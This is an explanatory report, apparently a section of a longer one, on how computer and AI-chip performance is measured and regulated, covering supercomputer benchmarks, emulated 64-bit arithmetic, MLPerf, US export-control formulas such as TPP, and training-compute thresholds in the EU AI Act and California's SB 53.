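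The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a dense system of equations. Programs can do this unusually fast because they can reuse each number many times. Buyers who wanted a high rank therefore had a reason to spend on arithmetic units instead of memory or faster links. Bill Kramer, who worked on the Blue Waters supercomputer in Illinois, accused some computing centers of doing this "to the detriment of the real work", according to insideHPC's *Does TOP500 Even Matter?* (2012). Blue Waters did not take part in the ranking.

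The TOP500 submission guidelines (2026) disqualify any system designed specifically to solve the LINPACK problem or built mainly to achieve a high rank. The organizers also contact a random sample of sites to verify entries. These checks would catch a machine that doesn't exist, but a useful machine with somewhat too little memory bandwidth would still pass.

The ranking is also incomplete because owners decide whether to submit results. The November 2026 list has only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 systems in the United States and 18 in China, but these totals exclude machines whose owners did not submit results. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a 64-bit peak of 3.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on its ordinary units alone, more than LineShine's. xAI's Colossus had more than 100,000 chips before 2025 but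 is not in the top ten. The TOP500 therefore uses the wrong number format for measuring AI compute and omits many of the largest machines.

### HPCG and HPL-MxP

Criticism of LINPACK led to two additional tests. One, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG), solves a system of linear equations in which almost every coefficient is zero, as in many simulations of heat, fluids or structures. The program stores only the nonzero coefficients and repeatedly improves an approximate solution.

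Each coefficient takes up 8 bytes, plus typically 4 for its position, and HPCG uses it for one multiplication and one addition before it needs the next. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it could perform at most about 0.56 trillion of these operations per second, or 1.6 percent of the 64-bit peak of its ordinary units. Speed on HPCG therefore depends mainly on memory, and HPL results don't predict it well. Japan's Fugaku is ninth on the June 2026 HPL list but third on HPCG. In an earlier edition of the HPCG ranking, Fugaku reached 3.0 percent of its peak speed and Aurora reached 0.3 percent.

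The other test, HPL-MxP, allows lower than 64-bit precision. Bronson Messer, director of science at the Oak Ridge supercomputing center, told OLCF (2021) that 64-bit speed determines how useful a machine is for science, but that many applications would benefit from lower precision for some operations.

HPL-MxP first solves the equations approximately, usually in a 16-bit format, and then improves the result in 64 bits. For example, suppose the equation is 3x = 1 and low-precision arithmetic gives 0.3 for one third. Putting x = 0.3 into the equation gives 0.9, which is 0.1 too low. Multiplying this error by the approximate third gives a correction of 0.03, so the next value is 0.33. Its error is 0.01, and the next correction gives 0.333. Each step adds another correct digit but needs only a rough value for one third. The recommended method in HPL-MxP for calculating the corrections is GMRES,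 which is more robust.

Dongarra and Luszczek explain that HPL-MxP uses the same operation count and accuracy check as HPL. The run time includes the time spent on corrections, but the extra operations aren't added to the count. Testers can therefore choose a format without deciding how much a 16-bit operation is worth. If the format is too coarse, the corrections take longer or fail to reach the required accuracy. However, the matrix is easier than HPL's, because the program generates it so that the solver can skip a step that normally limits rounding errors.

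The table compares the four fastest machines on HPL. Speeds are in 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the HPL-MxP figures are from June 2026.

| Machine | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |

LineShine is 22 percent faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. Its processors have no dedicated circuits for low precision, while El Capitan's AMD chips do. The ranking depends on which number formats the rules allow, even when the equations and the required accuracy are the same.

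### The dispute over emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Chip makers have been increasing low-precision speed much more than 64-bit speed. The Tensor Cores on NVIDIA's GH200, from the same generation as the H100, perform 1,979 trillion INT8 operations per second and 67 trillion in FP64. On the B200, the figures are 4,500 trillion and 40 trillion, as Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura note in *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025). The gap is so large that building a 64-bit matrix multiplication out of many 8-bit ones can be faster than computing it directly in FP64.

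The first version of this method, named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, cuts each long number into short slices. In decimal, for example, 1,234 × 5,678 becomes four products of two-digit numbers: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. Adding them with the right number of zeros gives the exact product, 7,006,652. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's version of HPL, quoted in the forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?*, a 53-bit mantissa and its sign need seven 8-bit slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes up to 49 matrix multiplications, though software can skip those too small to matter.

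The second version uses remainders. To multiply 7 by 8, one can calculate the product's remainders after division by 9 and 10, which are 2 and 6. The only number from 0 to 89 with both remainders is 56. For matrices, the software converts the entries to whole numbers and works with remainders small enough to fit in 8 bits. Each divisor requires one multiplication, and about 16 divisors are enough to match 64-bit accuracy.

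Rubin has two FP64 speeds. Its 64-bit circuits run at 33 trillion FLOP/s, while emulation reaches 200 trillion FLOP/s but only for matrix multiplication. The emulation presumably uses FP8, since dividing Rubin's INT8 speed of 250 trillion operations per second by 16 would give only about 16 trillion.

NVIDIA considers emulated FP64 genuine 64-bit arithmetic. "It's still FP64. It's not mixed precision", said Dan Ernst, who is responsible for its supercomputing products (TechBriefly, 2026). Dataconomy reports that Ernst also claims emulation is at least as accurate as the Tensor Cores' own FP64, and that Nicholas Malaya of AMD replied that he doubts good benchmark results carry over to physical simulations.

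Malaya and others at AMD have since tested the method. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, multiplied matrices of 32,768 × 32,768 numbers on three chips. Speeds are in trillions of 64-bit operations per second, and the second and third columns use 16 and 12 divisors:

| Chip | 64-bit circuits | Emulation with INT8 | Emulation with FP8 |
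|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 134 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36 | 127 | 67 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 74 |

The 67-fold gain on the GB300 is so large mainly because the chip's 64-bit circuits are slow. For small matrices, preparing and reassembling the numbers takes more time than the faster multiplication saves. At 1,024 × 1,024, INT8 emulation on the B200 ran at 29 percent of the speed of the 64-bit circuits. Emulation also needs extra memory. Three matrices of 40,960 × 40,960 numbers fill about 37.5 gigabytes, and the INT8 method with 16 divisors needs another 83 gigabytes.

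The emulation was accurate in ordinary tests, but the team also found inputs that made it fail. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. The 64-bit circuits gave the same answer as before. The emulated answers became less accurate and were clearly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. In the emulation, the numbers in a row share one scale factor, so very small values lose their digits next to very large ones, much as they do in MXFP4.

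In another test, emulation gave identical results on all three chips, while ordinary FP64 results from the 64-bit circuits differed slightly from chip to chip. This consistency helps anyone who needs to reproduce a calculation, but it does not make the emulated answers more correct.

AMD sells chips with fast 64-bit circuits, so it has an interest in this dispute, as NVIDIA does. Its more general objection is that most scientific programs would gain little, whatever the accuracy. Large matrix multiplications dominated the 64-bit work in only one of the eleven applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined. For the other ten, the relevant speed for Rubin is 33 trillion FLOP/s. AMD chose the eleven, but NVIDIA also lists a separate figure for matrix multiplication, which implies that the 200 trillion FLOP/s doesn't apply to other work.

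TOP500 excludes emulated results to keep its figures comparable. Emulation would also distort a measure of AI compute that counted every operation the hardware performs. If all operations count equally, a 64-bit multiplication counts as one operation on a 64-bit circuit but as 16 on a chip that emulates it with sixteen 8-bit operations. If operations are weighted by their bit width, the emulated version still counts twice as much, at 128 bits instead of 64. Under LINPACK's fixed operation count, both versions would count as the same amount of work.

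### Ironwood against El Capitan

In April 2025 Google introduced Ironwood, a new generation of its TPU chips, and said that a group of 9,216 of them offered more than 24 times the compute of El Capitan, then the top machine on the TOP500. Google gave figures of 42.5 exaFLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) for its own system and 1.7 exaFLOP/s for El Capitan.

The first number is a peak in FP8, and the second a measured speed in FP64. Changing what one counts for El Capitan changes the comparison completely:

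| Speed used for El Capitan | ExaFLOP/s | Ironwood's 42.5 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, measured with HPL in 2024 | 1.74 | 24 |
| FP64 peak | 2.75 | 15 |
| Mixed precision, measured with HPL-MxP | 16.7 | 2.5 |
| FP8 peak, dense | 87 | 0.5 |

El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each with a dense FP8 peak of about 1,960 trillion FLOP/s. In FP8, the format Google used for its own chips, El Capitan has about twice the peak speed of the Ironwood system. Google could have made a better case by comparing power use. An Ironwood system of this size draws roughly 10 megawatts and El Capitan about 30, so Ironwood offers around 1.4 times as much FP8 peak speed per watt.

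### Bailey's twelve ways

The Ironwood comparison follows a method that David Bailey, a mathematician at NASA's Ames Research Center, satirized in 1991. Tired of flattering reports about new parallel computers, he wrote a mock guide called "Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results on Parallel Computers". Its first piece of advice was to quote 32-bit speeds without mentioning the format, and preferably to compare them with a rival's 64-bit speeds.

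Several of the other tricks also have counterparts in AI:

| Bailey's advice | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Present the speed of an inner loop as that of the whole application | Quoting the speedup from 2:4 sparsity in the linear layers as if the complete model gained as much |
| Project results to a full system | Multiplying one chip's peak by the number of chips in a cluster |
| Count the operations of the parallel program, even if a better method needs fewer | Treating recomputed activations as useful work |
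| Show pretty pictures instead of performance | Offering one pair of similar images as evidence that sparsity on Rubin preserves accuracy |

The second trick is so common in AI that readers expect it. Few would call a cluster's total peak speed misleading if its owner stated the number format and labeled the figure as a peak. Bailey mainly objected to omissions that readers could not detect.

Bailey and colleagues at NASA also developed a remedy, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, first published the same year. They described the problems on paper and let programmers write their own code for each machine, but the rules required 64-bit arithmetic and a check of the answers.

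### MLPerf

A fixed accuracy requirement is harder to define for AI than for equations, because a model has no single correct set of parameters. MLPerf, which companies and universities launched in 2018, instead requires the model to reach a set level of performance. Each training test specifies a model, a dataset and a quality target, such as a loss on text the model was not trained on, and the score is the time taken to reach that target. Because chance affects how quickly a model learns, submitters have to repeat the run, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest.

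In the "closed" division, all submitters train the same model and can change only certain settings. The "open" division also allows other models and training methods, so it is more useful for presenting new ideas than for comparing chips. Even in the closed division, submitters can choose the number format, as long as the model reaches the target.

Measuring the time to reach a target accounts for differences between number formats without requiring the submitter or the reader to know what an operation in each format is worth. Suppose a 4-bit format doubles the speed at which a training run processes tokens but needs 36 percent more tokens to reach the same loss. The run finishes only 2 ÷ 1.36 = 1.47 times as fast, and the score reflects this smaller improvement.

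NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips using NVFP4 reached the closed-division training target for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 original Blackwell chips using FP8 in the previous round. NVIDIA also used NVFP4 to meet the targets for every other language model in the training tests.

The 1.9-fold gain is smaller than the peak specifications imply, since Blackwell Ultra's NVFP4 speed is three times Blackwell's FP8 speed. The gain also can't be credited to the format alone, because the second run used newer chips and NVIDIA had more time to improve its software. A run in FP8 on the same Blackwell Ultra chips would have separated these effects.

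The test is also short. In its 551 chip-hours, the chips could have performed only 3.0 × 10²² FLOP, even at full NVFP4 peak speed. Meta used over a thousand times as much, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, to train the original model. By the usual formula, the benchmark run could have covered at most about 12 billion tokens. The NVFP4 recipe that Agrusa and colleagues applied to every linear layer diverged only after 300 billion tokens, so a recipe that fails in long runs could still pass MLPerf.

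Longer tests would be too expensive. Entering the largest tests already requires engineers to prepare the runs and hundreds of chips to carry them out repeatedly. Few organizations besides chip makers and cloud companies can afford this, which leaves gaps in the results. Chip makers can also skip tests on which their chips do poorly.

The makers' engineers also tune their software for each model, so MLPerf times resemble SPEC's "peak" scores more than its "base" scores. Other developers may get much less performance from the same chips, as Beam's low utilization suggests.

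Forecasters have difficulty mainly because the tests keep changing. MLPerf replaced its GPT-3 training test with Llama 3.1 405B in 2025, and times for the two models are not comparable. New models keep the benchmark relevant and make it harder to tune for, but they break the trend line. A forecaster can link the two series only through systems that ran both tests. Newer benchmarks for running models have the same problem. Regulators have a different one, because they can't tell from a time on a standard model how much compute a developer used to train another model.

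## Export-control formulas for chip performance

A government that restricts exports of fast computers has to define "fast" in a way that exporters can check before shipping. The United States has used formulas for this since 1991. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, listed its requirements for a performance rating in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. Results from benchmarks such as LINPACK and MLPerf depend on software, so BIS has always started from a theoretical peak speed. It has twice changed how it adjusts that peak.

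### Composite Theoretical Performance

From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula adjusted each processor's speed for word length, the number of bits in the numbers it worked on:

adjusted speed = operations per second × (1/3 + bits ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3 and a 16-bit operation as 1/2. For a computer with several processors, the exporter added up their adjusted speeds, counting all but the fastest at a reduced rate.

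Under this formula, halving the number of bits reduces an operation's weight by less than half. NVIDIA's A100 doubles its speed each time the bits halve, from 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 1,248 trillion at 4 bits. CTP's weights would reduce these speeds to 156 and 468 trillion, so the chip would rate three times as high at 4 bits as at 16.

BIS dropped CTP for other reasons. Processors had become so complex that calculating the rating sometimes required a maker's confidential design details, and even then experts disagreed about the result. According to BIS, CTP also greatly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and came closer to their peak speed in practice.

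### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, accepted it unanimously, and the United States adopted it in April 2006:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit floating-point operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. BIS chose 0.9 because vector machines reached about 90% of their peak on the applications it cared about, so the weight is a crude utilization factor.

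The weights could reverse the ranking of two computers. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 ordinary AMD processors had a 64-bit peak of 21.3 trillion FLOP/s, 2.6 times that of an NEC SX-8 with 512 vector processors. After weighting, the Cray rated 6.4 WT and the NEC 7.4 WT.

APP also depends on the network. BIS counted all 4,096 processors of the Cray because a purpose-built network connected them. In a cluster of separate servers on a standard network such as Ethernet, it counted only the fastest server. A cluster of four-processor servers with similar AMD chips therefore had an APP of 0.006 WT, however many servers it had. By the same reasoning, 100,000 H100s in servers connected by Ethernet would have the APP of a single server.

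The formula is even less suited to AI because it ignores every format shorter than 64 bits. The H100's fastest 64-bit speed is 67 trillion FLOP/s, so at the weight of 0.3, a server with eight H100s rates about 161 WT. Eight Blackwell Ultra chips, at 1.4 trillion FLOP/s each, rate 3.4 WT, although they are much faster than H100s at AI work. BIS nevertheless kept APP in the rules for computers, with a limit of 70 WT, when it revised its newer formula for AI chips in 2023.

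### Total Processing Performance

In October 2022 BIS introduced controls on AI chips, along with a score that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) point out in *Back to Bits* that the first version took the number of bits from the longest input or output of an operation. An A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers but produces 32-bit totals, so an exporter who counted the total as the output would get twice the score of one who counted only the inputs.

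Commenters told BIS that they could calculate the score in several ways. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency gave it a name, Total Processing Performance (TPP), and a more exact definition:

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bit length

Several rules determine which numbers go into the formula:

- The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, so the first two terms together normally equal the speed on the chip's data sheet.
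- The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one therefore counts as an 8-bit operation.
- The speed is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes to be the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure.
- If a chip supports several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts.
- Only dense speeds count, even if the chip can also skip zeros.

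The main limit for data-center chips is 4,800. The A100 exceeds it by 4 percent, with 312 × 16 = 4,992. The table gives scores by format, calculated from the dense peaks in earlier sections:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
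| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

If BIS counted sparse speeds, the A100 would score 9,984 and Rubin 200,000. Because it counts only dense speeds, whether a chip needs a license doesn't depend on sparsity, a feature that few developers use.

### When bit weighting makes formats agree

Bit weighting gives two formats the same score if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. This was true of the A100, the H100 and the original Blackwell, so it made no difference which format an exporter used. Rubin's 8-bit operations are 4.4 times as fast as its 16-bit operations, so its 8-bit score is 2.2 times its 16-bit score. This difference makes the rule that the highest score counts much more important.

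It also gives designers a new way to lower a score. A chip with half the speed of a Blackwell Ultra would score 20,000 in its 16-bit and 8-bit formats but 30,000 in NVFP4. Its maker could lower the TPP to 20,000 by slowing only the 4-bit operations by a third. A developer who trains in FP8 or BF16 would not notice any difference.

Bit weighting undervalues 4-bit operations for training, but counting a chip's full 4-bit peak overstates its training speed, because no developer runs a whole training job at that peak. These two errors partly cancel. From the A100 to Rubin, TPP rises 28-fold, fairly close to the 35-fold growth in useful training speed estimated earlier for a mixture of NVFP4 and BF16. The 16-bit peak grows much less than useful training speed, and the peak in the fastest floating-point format grows much more, though a different mixture of formats would change the comparison.

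Hawkins and Vuduc see the repeated changes to the formula as a sign that the rules lack a principled basis. They propose a measure based on information theory that gives results similar to TPP's for ordinary digital chips.

### Chips designed for the limits

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its score was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA responded by slowing the links. The A800, a version of the A100 for China, had links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, and the H800's links also ran at 400. Neither chip lost any AI arithmetic speed, so the H800 still scored more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

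DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s at ordinary utilization despite their slower links. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as useful for training AI models as the controlled ones. It removed the condition on link speed, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls.

Without that condition, a buyer could still have assembled the same capacity from many smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

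performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The area includes all logic chips in the package that use modern, non-planar transistors. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of 6.04. If a maker cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density. The 2023 rule would still cover them:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
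|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful chips (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The codes in brackets are the entries in the US control list. Splitting the A100 design into four chips instead of three would give each chip a TPP of 1,248, below every limit in the table. The buyer would have to connect more chips, which would be more expensive and slower, so the density rule makes this workaround less attractive but doesn't prevent it.

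NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, fits just below these limits. Its stated speed is 148 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 296 trillion in FP8, for a TPP of 2,368. It uses a chip of the H100's size, 814 square millimeters, with much of the computing hardware switched off. The unused area still counts, so the density is only 2.9. A small chip with the same TPP would have cost less to make but exceeded the density limit of 3.2.

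BIS had faced a similar question with APP. A manufacturer could sell a computer with some of its speed locked and unlock the rest later for a fee. BIS decided that exporters should rate such a computer by its speed as shipped, as long as only the manufacturer or its agent could unlock the rest.

The 2023 rule exempts gaming cards and other chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. Below that threshold, a chip's legal status therefore depends partly on how its maker advertises it. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so the company introduced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,700.

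### Memory bandwidth

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed limits text generation when a chip serves only a few users at once, so the H20 can be up to 19 percent faster at this task.

The H20 keeps its advantage until its arithmetic circuits become the bottleneck. With 44 simultaneous users and a BF16 model, the H100 reads parameters fast enough for about 147 trillion operations per second, close to the H20's peak of 148 trillion. With more users the H100 is faster, and with several hundred it is more than six times as fast. This calculation ignores the memory traffic of the attention step, but it shows why one score cannot rank these two chips for all uses.

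The H20 was below all the TPP and density limits, but in April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The Institute for Progress reported in December 2025 that the government had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities.

In January 2026, BIS made memory bandwidth part of a published limit in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A month earlier, President Trump had announced that the United States would allow sales of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. Exporters still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications for China case by case, instead of presuming it will deny them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

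| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Half a Blackwell Ultra | 30,000 | 4,000 | no |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 8,000 | no |

The limits are just above the MI325X's specifications, so BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the numbers to fit. The fourth row matches press descriptions of the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that the Trump administration had decided not to export. Its 8-bit score of 20,000 would qualify it for case-by-case review. It fails only because of its 4-bit speed, which Chinese developers might hardly use for training.

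The new limits did not replace the older ones, which still determine whether a chip needs a license at all. Confusing the two can distort a comparison. The Institute for Progress wrote that the H100 and H200 exceed the TPP limits "by almost 10x", which is correct for the limit of 1,600 that applies to dense chips. Their TPP is only 3.3 times the 4,800 limit and is below the 21,000 limit.

### The rules in late 2026

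BIS still uses TPP, and its latest changes concern who can use controlled chips and where. Chinese companies had been renting these chips in other countries, and limits on shipments to China don't prevent that. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also extends license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers.

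Such a rule can use TPP to define which chips it covers, but TPP doesn't measure whether a customer's use of them is significant. That depends on how many chips the customer rents and for how long. A customer who rents 1,000 H200s for a day and one who rents 100,000 for a year use chips with the same TPP.

The January rule, by contrast, still depends on where the exporter ships from. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the more favorable review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS continues to presume denial for the same H200 shipped to China from another country.

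### Checking a data sheet

Anyone with a chip's data sheet can usually calculate its TPP in a minute. An exporter can do this before signing a contract, and a customs officer can repeat the calculation. This ease is a major advantage for a rule that thousands of companies have to follow. A benchmark score would require a working chip, suitable software and agreement on how much tuning to allow.

However, the calculation is only as reliable as the data sheet, which the chip's maker writes. BIS has added safeguards where it trusts makers less. An independent laboratory in the United States must test an H200 before it goes to China, which BIS says is partly to verify the chip's performance. Because TPP is based on the theoretical maximum, a slow test result would not lower a chip's score, but a result above the stated peak would show that the maker had understated that peak. If BIS has not approved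 the designer of an advanced chip, factories and packaging companies must presume that the chip belongs in the most powerful category. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut this presumption.

Even an accurate data sheet does not show how fast a chip runs in practice. AMD's MI300X has the same stated 16-bit peak as the MI325X, which gives it a TPP about 32 percent higher than the H100's. In SemiAnalysis' training tests, the MI300X was no faster than the H100. If the purpose of the controls is to limit how much AI training a country can do, TPP overstated the MI300X's risk at the time of those tests. Better software could later make the chip as fast in training as its TPP suggests, without changing the chip or its TPP.

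BIS acknowledged this problem in 2006, when it noted that software tuning could double an application's speed. It accepted the inaccuracy to keep the formula simple, and used APP's two weights to correct for the largest known difference between types of processor. A similar correction for AI chips would need a utilization factor for each maker or design. Utilization can change within months as software improves, and companies would have a commercial reason to dispute every factor. TPP avoids those disputes by treating every chip as if it could run at its stated peak.

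## Counting operations for training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold applies to a model and its developer, who takes on extra legal duties once training uses more than a set number of operations. Developers can estimate the operation count before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model can do. Export controls instead apply to chips, however buyers use them, and their formula multiplies operations by bit length. None of the main compute thresholds does this.

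### The thresholds and their status

| Rule | Threshold | Operations named in the text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | floating-point | in force, with fines since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | integer or floating-point | in force since January 2026 |

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider can contest this presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones,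 and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A lower figure of 10²³ FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. GPT-3, trained with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, would exceed it.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but mainly to address other problems, such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's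 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters, with a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. At dense peak speed, reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s in BF16, 51,000 H100s in FP8, or 2,900 Rubin chips in NVFP4. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

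The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adopted the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law covers a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, but many of the duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

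Some bills have added a cost condition. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a newly trained model only if its operations also cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also had a dollar threshold before it became law, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 has no dollar threshold for training costs.

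### Whether integer operations count

Article 3(67) of the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). The Act describes these numbers as an integer of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. FP8 and FP4 fit this description, but INT8 does not because it has no exponent. A literal reading would therefore exclude most of the operations used to train a model in INT8.

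A literal reading would also count an "assignment", even though it stores a value without calculating anything and the usual methods of estimating training compute leave it out. The MX standard also includes an 8-bit integer format in which each block shares a power-of-two scale. A lawyer could argue that values in this format are integers scaled by an exponent, and therefore floating-point numbers.

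Few developers could exploit the gap today. Rubin runs INT8 at one seventieth of its FP8 speed, so training in integers to avoid the law would be very slow on NVIDIA's newest chips. The Commission could also still designate a model trained this way. But chip makers have changed which formats they favor before, and the American wording requires no extra work. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler likewise use the word "operations" because most training uses floating-point numbers at present, but this could change.

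### What the Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities:

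| Work | Counts toward 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public, including discarded samples | yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the new model incorporates | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behavior) | no |
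| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | no |
| Training a "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate | no |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | no |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | no |

The rule on synthetic data can add a lot to the total. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion for training. Generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter, so the developer has to count 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all 5 trillion tokens, which is a fifth of the threshold. Counting only the tokens it kept would give 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

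The exception for public data creates a loophole. A developer that published its own 5 trillion tokens could apparently remove the whole 2 × 10²⁴ from its total without changing the model. The Commission made the exception because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

The guidelines and SB 53 both include compute used after pretraining. Heim and Koessler argued against this in 2024. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and that developers would have to recalculate the total for every modified version. Reinforcement learning has since made the first argument much weaker.

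### The two permitted methods

Providers can use any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. The guidelines describe a hardware-based method and an architecture-based method, the same two that Epoch AI uses. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts the usual approximation of training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

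Under either method, "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision".

The guidelines' condition for using the approximation seems to contain a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the text length in tokens, so that attention adds little to the total. Almost every language model meets this condition, since a model with a billion parameters would meet it even with texts of a hundred million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite for the formula, compared the text length with the network's width instead. A provider who relied on the published condition could leave out many attention operations.

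One of the Commission's examples shows how uncertain the hardware method can be. "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which the guidelines convert to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilization. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that much compute would correspond to about 108 trillion training tokens. This is three times as many as for any other language model in the list, so a much lower utilization is more plausible.

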